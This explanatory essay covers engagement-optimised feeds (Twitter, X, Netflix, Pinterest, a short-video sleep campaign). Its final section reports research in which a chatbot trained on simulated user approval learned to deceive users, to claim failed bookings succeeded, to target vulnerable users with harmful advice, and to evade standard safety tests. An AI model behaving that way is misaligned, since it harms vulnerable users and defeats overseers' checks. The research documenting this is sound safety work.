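Facebook's formula treated comments and reactions as signs that people valued a post. Researchers can also ask people about each post and compare their answers with what a feed shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They tested whether a feed that ranks posts by engagement also satisfies people's stated preferences, meaning what people say they value. Economists have often trusted behaviour more than stated preferences, because what people say may not predict what they do.

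### Three versions of one feed

The researchers recruited 806 US adults through an online crowd-working site in February 2023. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension they installed collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects people's choices about whom to follow, so any difference between the two feeds comes from the ranking.

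At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by ten kinds of predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or spend at least two minutes on it.

Participants then answered questions about every tweet from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They rated the emotions the tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the other political side and whether it made them feel better or worse about that side.

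The table gives the main differences between Twitter's feed and the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
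| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking made the feed much angrier and only slightly more satisfying. People wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so an operator who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred it.

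People in the audit rated the ranked tweets slightly higher on average than the chronological ones, so it does not show that a chronological feed is better overall. The audit captured only one moment for each person, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The political findings were similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the same tweets, so they do not seem to depend on readers' own biases.

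### The drawback of giving people what they ask for

The researchers built a third feed from the participants' answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. This feed contained more happiness than Twitter's and less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility.

However, hostility fell almost entirely because the new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new feed also looked less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. A ranking that gave users what they asked for could therefore reinforce their existing beliefs.

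Many tweets had the same score, so Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side instead of at random. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more from their own side. But the rule came from the researchers' judgement about what is good for society, not from the users' answers. A real platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

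### How X's ranking has changed

Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula also weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

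Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 US users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. People mostly followed accounts whose posts matched the values they said they held, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

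The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did. People often reply to object, so a formula that favours replies may show them more posts they object to. The evidence for this explanation is limited. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these were replies if the share was 6.8%, as it was for engagement in general.

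In January 2026 X released the code for a new algorithm based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the algorithm relies on predictions of engagement instead of hand-designed features. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions. In July, X began to favour replies from people a user follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post.

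Peter Mick, an X user who follows each release of the code, reported in December that a predicted "not interested" now subtracts 55.72 points from a post's score, up from 43.2 in August. A predicted like adds 0.708 (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). At these weights, a 1.3% chance of "not interested" cancels out a 100% chance of a like. Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. The labels would stop predicted replies from adding to those posts' scores, but he could not confirm that X had switched this on.

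"Not interested" is a stated preference, so X gives some weight to what users say. But the button records only dislike, and only from people who bother to click it. Most of the other known signals are forms of engagement. The audit's figures apply to the 2023 formula, and researchers would have to repeat the audit to find out whether the new formula has the same effects.

### Two selves in one user

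Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer an explanation for why people use things more than they want to. Their example is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will take it away. A platform that cares only about its users can make the same mistake, because it can see what they consume but not what they want.

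In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one user, who sees posts one at a time. After each post, the impulsive self moves on to the next with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness", without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each post while it is interested, and it stays interested after each post with probability *q*. Viewing each post also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

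A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts, each worth *v* − *W* after subtracting the cost. The impulsive self may then keep the user there for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more posts, which bring no value and still cost *W* each. Adding the two phases gives

posts per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

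The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects a visit to have negative value.

In an invented example, *v* is 1.6, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness, *p* | Posts per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | User quits | 0 |

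Each of the first three increases adds one post to the visit and removes one point of value. The platform sees its figures improve steadily until the user suddenly goes "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

The platform could also have lengthened visits by making its content more interesting. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 0.875, the user again sees an average of 8 posts, but the visit is worth 4.8. An A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do, would show the same increase from 5 posts to 8 in both cases.

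Some moreishness can be good for users, because content that grabs people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in *p*. The value of a visit rises from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at a *p* of about 0.87, where the average visit lasts more than 11 posts. Engagement rises smoothly throughout, so it is a good guide to the value of a visit until *p* reaches 0.5 and a bad one after that.

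The model leaves out habit, since past visits do not change what the user wants. It also assumes users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them. It shows how longer use could go with lower value to the user, but not how often this happens on real platforms.

### From watch time to surveys

A platform needs information besides the length of visits to tell these cases apart, and surveys are one source. YouTube, the best-known example, originally recommended videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. It later added surveys that ask some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, as its vice president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, explained in 2021. YouTube counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and uses a model to predict ratings for viewers who do not answer.

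This excludes videos that people regret watching, at least if they regret them by the time of the survey. But longer videos still count for more, so an hour-long video rated four stars contributes six times as much valued watch time as a ten-minute video rated five. The predicted ratings are also a proxy for the real ones, which are a proxy for wellbeing.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that, according to Milli and colleagues, brought together 18 experts across seven platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms use models that predict users' survey answers about individual posts, and that using these predictions to rank posts can improve retention, meaning how many users keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues consider wider use of such surveys one of the most promising near-term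 options. They found little public information on a more ambitious approach, in which a platform surveys users about their lives and steers its recommendations towards long-term outcomes such as wellbeing.

Platforms still rely mainly on engagement, partly because it is much easier to predict than survey answers. Few people answer surveys, whereas everyone who uses a platform produces engagement data.

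### What Netflix and Pinterest train on

Two recent papers show which signals large companies use to look beyond the next click. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix recommender built on a language model. It reads a written summary of what a member has watched and ranks the whole catalogue. The researchers train it on what members did next, and count long viewing sessions and strong explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, as successes.

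Netflix weights its recommender's training examples using separate reward models, which estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with good long-term outcomes. A play with a weight of 3 influences the recommender three times as much as a play with a weight of 1. Li and colleagues call these estimates "long-term satisfaction proxies". In their examples, engagement earns a high value if it encourages members to return, explore more of the catalogue, or stay engaged over time. Other rewards serve business aims, such as balancing films against games and live events.

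Netflix tested GenRec on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks. Its core metric was 0.006% higher than with the existing recommender, a statistically significant difference. Li and colleagues do not say what the metric is or report asking members whether they were more satisfied.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) state their aim more openly, in the title of *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. They work at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins. They searched for behaviour that predicts when an occasional user will become a regular one. An occasional user was active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and a regular one on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% of occasional users became regular ones.

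The best predictors that a user would become regular were saving pins, moving from one pin to related ones, and exploring several subjects in depth. Users who skimmed many subjects also seemed more likely to become regular, but they were less likely to once the researchers adjusted for how many pins each person had seen. The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one user who became regular and one who did not, the model would pick the right one 65% to 70% of the time.

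Pinterest turned these findings into three rewards. The table compares them with Netflix's examples.

| Company | What the system learns to favour | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Engagement that encourages members to come back | Return visits |
| Netflix | Engagement that lasts over time | Continued use |
| Netflix | Exploring more of the catalogue | Breadth of use |
| Pinterest | Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session | Deeper sessions |
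| Pinterest | Fewer pins that people open and quickly abandon | Wasted clicks |
| Pinterest | Engaging with subjects new to the user | Breadth of use |

All six are forms of use. Some probably reflect value better than time spent does, since a person who saves a recipe is likely to want it. Wang and colleagues justify the rewards on the grounds that deeper actions go with longer sessions, longer sessions with faster return, and faster return with retention. They acknowledge that this evidence is observational. People who already like Pinterest may simply save more, stay longer and return sooner.

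Pinterest's penalty for abandoned pins shows how the company's oversight works. It first penalised any pin that people closed within one second without doing anything further, and overall figures for its home feed improved. But when Pinterest measured the effects for longer, it found that less active users were using the platform less and returning less often. The researchers found that a half-second view was already more meaningful for these users, so they lowered the threshold for them to 0.5 seconds. In the next test, activity rose among both less active and more active users. Total time spent rose by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer pins.

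Pinterest noticed the problem because it kept measuring after the first good result and looked at groups of users separately. But it was looking for a fall in use, so if the penalty had made people return more and feel worse, it would have counted the result as a success. Its main measure, the "successful session", is any session in which someone takes at least one listed action, such as saving, searching or opening a pin.

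### Whether retention is a good enough proxy

Critics such as Denton and colleagues say that retention is just engagement over a longer period. People may come back out of habit, or because their friends are there. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by 16 experts for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, cites Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

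Defenders of retention reply that people eventually stop using what does not serve them. Someone in the middle of a feed may scroll on impulse, but they have more room to reflect when deciding the next day whether to open the app again. In the preprint of their audit, Milli and colleagues (2023) describe a recommender that treats return visits as evidence of people's more considered preferences. The workshop's finding that satisfaction surveys can improve retention suggests that satisfaction and retention often go together. So does the earlier experiment on ideal preferences, in which people were less inclined to return to a service that merely gave them what they wanted in the moment.

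The two-selves model supports part of this reply. Its user quits when visits become harmful, so returning shows that they expect a visit to be worth something, but not how much. In the example above, the user keeps returning while the value of a visit falls from 3 to 0, and the platform would see retention drop only at the last step. If a habit or a notification prompts the impulsive self to open the app, people might return even when a visit leaves them worse off.

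Some evidence supports the critics. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were induced to stop using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. That is hard to explain if people return because the service is good for them. Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and the researchers assumed that good moods bring people back. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Neither finding is decisive, because a break from social media is a much bigger change than a new ranking formula, and the audit recorded reactions to single tweets.

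*Better Feeds* accepts some engagement signals. It treats a purchase, a survey answer or a long comment as better evidence of what people want than a click or passive scrolling. Including long comments is questionable, because Facebook's formula scored arguments highly for the long comments they contained, and Epstein and colleagues found that replies matched people's values poorly.

### What would settle it

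The most useful evidence would come from experiments that measure return visits and wellbeing in the same people. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run continuous "holdout" experiments, in which some users do not receive design changes for at least 12 months. Platforms would have to publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. They would also have to disclose how they measure long-term value to users and how they judge their product teams. The second disclosure matters because a team whose bonus depends on raising weekly use has little reason to pursue anything else.

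A holdout experiment might still not show whether a feed improved wellbeing if the platform defined long-term value as retention, because retention would then be both the target and the measure of success. Finding out would require asking people in both groups, including those who had stopped using the service, about their feelings and their lives. If only remaining users answered, a feed that drove away its unhappiest users would appear to have made people happier.

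Many such experiments could settle the question for a given platform. If changes that increased return visits usually improved wellbeing too, retention would be a reasonable proxy there. If the two were unrelated, or if some changes brought people back more often and left them worse off, the critics would be right. Platforms would need to keep checking, because retention, like other proxies, can become a worse measure of wellbeing once they optimise for it (Goodhart's law).

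Effects on wellbeing would probably be small, but large platforms could detect them. An experiment needs about 39,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Netflix has hundreds of millions of members and used a tenth of its traffic to test GenRec. It would be harder to persuade enough people to answer and to make sure that those who do are similar in both groups. A holdout on a social network would also have the same weakness as the 2020 election experiment, because both groups would see posts written for the ordinary feed.

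A recommender with good evidence about wellbeing could also learn when to recommend nothing. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two rules for systems that suggest places to go. Under the first, the system makes a suggestion only if the outing is likely enough to be worth the journey; under the second, only if the outing is expected to be nearly as good as the best alternative. The paper tests the rules on simulated travellers because a real platform cannot observe how each person would have fared without the suggestion.

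## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, showed some users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Those users then watched more late-night video than the comparison group, and the difference was still measurable eight weeks after the campaign. Researchers working with the platform published the results in June 2026.

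### One extra clip in the feed

The app plays one full-screen video after another. A typical user receives about 400 recommendations a day, watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends roughly 1.8 hours on the app. The recommender narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores each one for the user and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring ones to the phone. The score combines predictions of the user's behaviour, such as how long they will watch and whether they will like or share the video. The company weights these predictions to suit its business goals, and its income from advertising, virtual gifts and shopping depends on how much people use the app.

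For the campaign, 28 actors, singers, comedians and other celebrities recorded clips that mostly lasted less than 30 seconds. They spoke to viewers like friends and reminded them that it was late. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform changed the score of these clips for the treatment group:

score of a reminder = usual score + *b*

The company has not disclosed the size of the boost, *b*. Suppose a video needs 50 points to appear in the next batch and a reminder scores 42. A boost of 10 would put the reminder in the feed in place of another video, but a boost of 5 would have no effect. The boost ended for each user after one reminder, so the campaign directly changed at most about one in 400 of a day's recommendations. The formula for all other videos stayed the same.

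The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from each group, all of whom had used the app on the first day. Before the campaign, the two samples were almost identical in gender, type of location, phone price and use of the app.

### Eight weeks of extra viewing

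During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking did not cover, did not change significantly.

The researchers also compared the groups' weekly use, which gives slightly different figures for the campaign itself.

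| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| Week 1 after | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| Week 4 after | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| Week 6 after | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| Week 8 after | +3.60% | No significant difference |

The evidence is strong for a lasting rise in late-night use but weaker for a rise in total use, where the difference passed the usual 5% significance test in only three of the eight weeks after the campaign. Adding up the weekly differences suggests that more than twice as much extra late-night viewing occurred after the campaign as during it, so a platform that stopped measuring when the campaign ended would have missed most of the effect.

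Because the platform assigned people at random, the boost is by far the most likely cause of the difference. However, both groups used a recommender that learned from everyone's behaviour. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains how data from a treatment group can train the algorithm that serves the control group. Brennan and Lin (2023) found in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* that such sharing affected the results of a large A/B test on a real recommender. If the reminders also led the platform to change the control group's feeds in the same direction, the true effect was larger than the measured one. The researchers expected this distortion to be small because the treatment group was only a tenth of users.

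### The effect on people who saw a reminder

Only 18.48% of the treatment group received a reminder. The ordinary ranking also gave one to 2.26% of the control group. The boost therefore changed whether people saw a reminder for about 16% of the treatment group, who must account for nearly all of the extra viewing.

Suppose 1,000 control users average 10 minutes of late-night viewing each (an invented figure), or 10,000 minutes in total. A 14.75% increase would add 1,475 minutes among 1,000 treated users. If that increase came entirely from the 162 who saw a reminder because of the boost, they each watched about 9 minutes more. The researchers calculated that these users' late-night use rose by 92.85% and their total use by 13.51%.

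The first of these figures compares the increase with the average for all users, which makes it look as if the reminder nearly doubled people's late-night viewing. About a third of the sample never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign, which lowers that average. In the example, the control users who did open it at night would average about 15 minutes, so 9 extra minutes would be a rise of about 60%. The percentage would be even lower if the people who saw a reminder were heavier night viewers than most.

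### What the recommender may have learned

The researchers think the campaign revealed a taste that the recommender had underestimated. Before the campaign, it had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The boost put a celebrity's clip in their feeds. If a user watched the clip to the end, the recommender was trained to treat that as interest in similar videos, even though the celebrity had asked the user to leave. The recommender then chose videos that suited these users better, and they watched more.

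A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical model shows why this could outlast the campaign. Let *T* be the share of celebrity-related videos that would make a user watch most, and *s* the share the feed contains. The amount watched is

1 − (*T* − *s*)²

In this example with invented numbers, *T* is 0.5, but the recommender estimates it at 0.2 and sets *s* to match. Because each revision has a drawback, it revises the feed only if new data move its estimate by more than 0.05. Data from ordinary viewing reveal little about celebrity videos and move the estimate a tenth of the way towards the true value, to 0.23, so the feed stays the same. The campaign produces more informative data, which move the estimate halfway, to 0.35, so the recommender revises the feed.

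| Stage | Celebrity share, *s* | Amount watched |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 0.20 | 0.910 |
| During the boost | 0.40 | 0.990 |
| Afterwards, with the campaign's data | 0.35 | 0.978 |
| Afterwards, without a campaign | 0.20 | 0.910 |

The care-home assistant had a similar problem. It stopped suggesting walks, so it could not learn that their reward had risen. One more trial would have helped the resident, whereas the recommender used what it learned from its trial to keep people watching.

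In this model the improvement is permanent, but the real effect on late-night use roughly halved between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign. This may be because the recommender kept learning about the control group's tastes too, or because the interest in celebrities was partly temporary.

### How well the tests support this explanation

The long-lasting rise in viewing doesn't fit well with the idea that the clips were a novelty, or that they persuaded people late-night entertainment was worthwhile. The researchers would expect either effect to fade once the boost ended, and a novelty should also mainly affect viewing of the reminders themselves. Habit fits better, because someone who has stayed up late for a week may continue. The researchers reply that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of recommended videos changed across many of the 38 categories they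 examined. But the ranking score takes the time of day into account, so extra viewing at night could itself have changed the mix.

The categories whose share of recommendations grew most tended to be those often recommended to celebrity fans before the campaign. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommendations over the following eight weeks. But celebrity videos themselves rose only from 2.03% to about 2.04%, which is odd if the recommender had detected an unmet taste for celebrities.

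The researchers also tested whether the clips had acted as advertisements and made people fonder of celebrities. They separated what the app recommended from the proportion of recommendations that people watched. They reasoned that an advertisement would mainly raise that proportion for categories popular with celebrity fans. The proportion rose in almost every category, with no statistically significant link to celebrity content. Live-stream viewing did not change significantly, which counts against a general increase in attachment to the app.

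This makes it less likely that advertising is the whole explanation, but the researchers accept that they cannot rule it out. A recommender that follows behaviour would respond in much the same way to a new taste as to one it had overlooked. If a clip made someone fonder of celebrities, the app would start to recommend more celebrity videos, just as it would if the person had always liked them.

The researchers also compared people by how many celebrity videos they had received before the campaign. They expected the largest changes in the middle of the range, where the recommender had some but inconclusive evidence of interest. The share of celebrity videos rose by 1.13% and 1.71% in the second- and third-highest fifths, compared with 0.62% in the two lowest fifths and almost nothing in the highest. However, none of these groups differed from the highest fifth by a statistically significant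 amount, so the test adds little evidence.

The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that the boost increased late-night viewing and good evidence that the feed changed afterwards. It gives weaker evidence about why. A follow-up could show some people a celebrity clip without the bedtime message and others the message from a stranger. A third group could see the original clips while the platform kept their behaviour out of the training data. If late-night viewing rose only among people whose responses the recommender could learn from, the researchers' explanation would be much more convincing.

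### Whether the viewers were worse off

Nobody measured the users' sleep or wellbeing. Some of the extra viewing may have replaced another app, or entertained people who could not sleep anyway. Viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. is still a reason for concern. Uttara Ananthakrishnan has found causal evidence that taking up short-form video affects screen time and sleep, according to the University of Washington Foster School's *We’ve Long Suspected TikTok Was Stealing Our Sleep. Now There’s Proof*.

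Less viewing does not guarantee greater wellbeing either. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which researchers paid some participants to stop using the app for four weeks. To the researchers' surprise, stopping lowered these participants' mental health.

The reminder campaign nevertheless failed to reduce late-night use, which was its stated purpose. It may have worked slightly for people who had not used the app at night in the week before it began. Their late-night use was about 2% lower with the boost, but the difference was significant only at the looser 10% level. The campaign also overlapped with China's May Day holiday, when more people can sleep late, so an ordinary working week might give a different result.

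### Keeping a reminder out of the training data

The clips were meant to get people to stop watching, but the scoring formula still favoured videos that would keep them watching. The recommender used whatever people did in response to the clips as data for pursuing that objective. Ending the boost stopped the extra reminders but did not erase what the recommender had learned from them. To undo the effect, an operator would have to restore an earlier version of the recommender or remove the campaign's data and retrain it.

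Even if the platform had excluded responses to the reminders from the start, the recommender would still have learned from the videos someone watched if they stayed for another half-hour after a reminder. The platform would still have needed to compare late-night use in the two groups for weeks afterwards. Counting how many people received or watched a reminder would not have revealed the problem, because someone who watched it to the end and kept scrolling would have counted as a success.

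A reminder can also appear outside the feed. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested an Android app with 104 people. When the app detected that someone had been scrolling through short videos for more than 15 minutes, it randomly used a pop-up suggesting a break, a gradual change that made the video harder to see, or a gradually stronger vibration. The pop-up got people to stop soonest, but their opinion of it fell rapidly if they did not act on it at once. Ratings of the visual change fell less. The study lasted only seven days. It compared the reminders with one another but not with having none, so it does not show how much any of them reduced scrolling.

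When a separate app shows a pop-up, the platform's recommender can learn from when people leave and what they watch if they stay. Their reactions to the pop-up do not directly indicate which videos they like, because it is not a recommended video.

### Changing what the recommender optimises

An operator could instead change the objective, so that the system's learning supports the correction. Suppose a celebrity video leads someone to watch for ten more minutes at 2 a.m. If the recommender's reward counts each minute as +1, the video scores +10 and the recommender will favour similar videos. If each minute between 1 and 5 a.m. counts as −1, the video scores −10 and the recommender will learn to avoid them.

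Late-night minutes are still a proxy for lost sleep. The recommender could raise its score by keeping people watching until 12.59, or by showing videos so dull that viewers switch to another app and stay awake. The penalty would also make the app worse for people who work nights and watch when they get home. The operator would need sleep data from outside the app to find out whether the new objective worked.

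Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the ranking in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and gave some of them one of five alternative rankings for six months. A browser extension reordered, removed or added posts each time the platform supplied a feed. The rankings favoured posts that might appeal across political divides or inform people about the news. The re-ranking continued for as long as people kept the extension, whereas the sleep campaign boosted one clip per person.

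On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between political camps by a small but statistically significant amount, about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly more negative experiences, and the researchers found no effect on wellbeing, which the rankings had not been built to raise. The platforms' own algorithms still selected the original posts, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a platform retrained its recommender for a new objective.

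Some participants in the Douyin experiment were also paid to turn off personalised recommendations for four weeks. They used the app less afterwards than the comparison group and reported working or studying more efficiently, whereas people paid to stop using Douyin showed no significant change in later use. The abstract gives no sample size or effect size, but the contrast suggests that changing the recommendations can have a more lasting effect on use than a temporary break.

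A platform may have little reason to change its objective. The sleep-reminder researchers point out that companies could use similar campaigns to discover unmet demand, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the campaign's original purpose. A regulator may be more willing to demand a change. In February 2026, the European Commission said that TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It wanted effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and changes to the recommender.

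In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* criticised TikTok's feed for recommending more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness or body image. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the proposed remedies include changing how the algorithm prioritises videos. These findings and those from February are preliminary. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

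## Language models trained on the approval of simulated users

The short-video recommender could only choose among existing clips. A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, so training can shape what it says to them in much finer detail. Many chatbots also have a thumbs-up button, and companies can train on the clicks at almost no cost. In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training could lead to. They used simulated users, partly because testing harmful advice on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

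### Turning ratings into approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations and the simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. Each rating was an average weighted by the simulated user's probability of giving each score, so a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 5 counted as 7.1.

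The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, and used the updated chatbot for the next batch of conversations. Real users give feedback only occasionally, and the simulated users were bad at following instructions to do the same, so the researchers derived the thumbs from ratings instead.

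| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | No mention of an error, although the booking tool always failed | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action, which the simulation made a good experience | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
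| Politics | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the original model had mostly behaved well and training could reinforce worse behaviour only if it first appeared by chance in the model's replies. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

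In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication taken from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan "a clever one" and told her how to avoid notice. In the booking setting, users could not see that the tool had failed, so they rated the chatbot's answer before they could discover it was a lie. The care-home assistant's reward had the same flaw, because the smile count ended before the harm appeared.

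### When one user in fifty rewards harm

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is least plausible for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, rated harmful validation highly. The others could make their own decisions and did not reward it.

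Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable group shrank. An example with invented ratings shows why training rewards this strategy.

| Strategy | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
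| Validates everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Validates only vulnerable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The sensible majority keeps the chatbot from flattering everyone, because doing so would more than halve its rating. But this does not protect the minority, because a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart scores highest by treating them differently.

The chatbot learned whom to target even without a note saying that someone was gullible. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of each kind of user, favourite colour was the only difference between the profiles, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another run, nothing in the opening messages distinguished the groups, so the chatbot had to infer the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with the others.

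### Why averages and standard tests missed it

In the invented example, targeting vulnerable users raises the average rating by only 0.12 points, which an operator would probably mistake for a slight improvement. Reading conversations might not reveal the problem either, because a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none with a vulnerable user.

Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxicity (rude or hateful language) and sycophancy (unjustified agreement with the user or praise of them). The scores often barely changed after training, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% had done so, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. The tests use general questions that lack the cues the chatbot had learned to respond to. A toxicity test is also unlikely to catch a warm, polite reply that encourages someone to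 steal.

A better test would have someone examine the chatbot's replies to the kinds of user it was trained on. Only the company that trained it can easily do this, because outsiders do not have the training conversations.

The chatbot's written reasoning could also mislead a reviewer. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

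### Two partial remedies

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so an operator who relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to recognise as deception.

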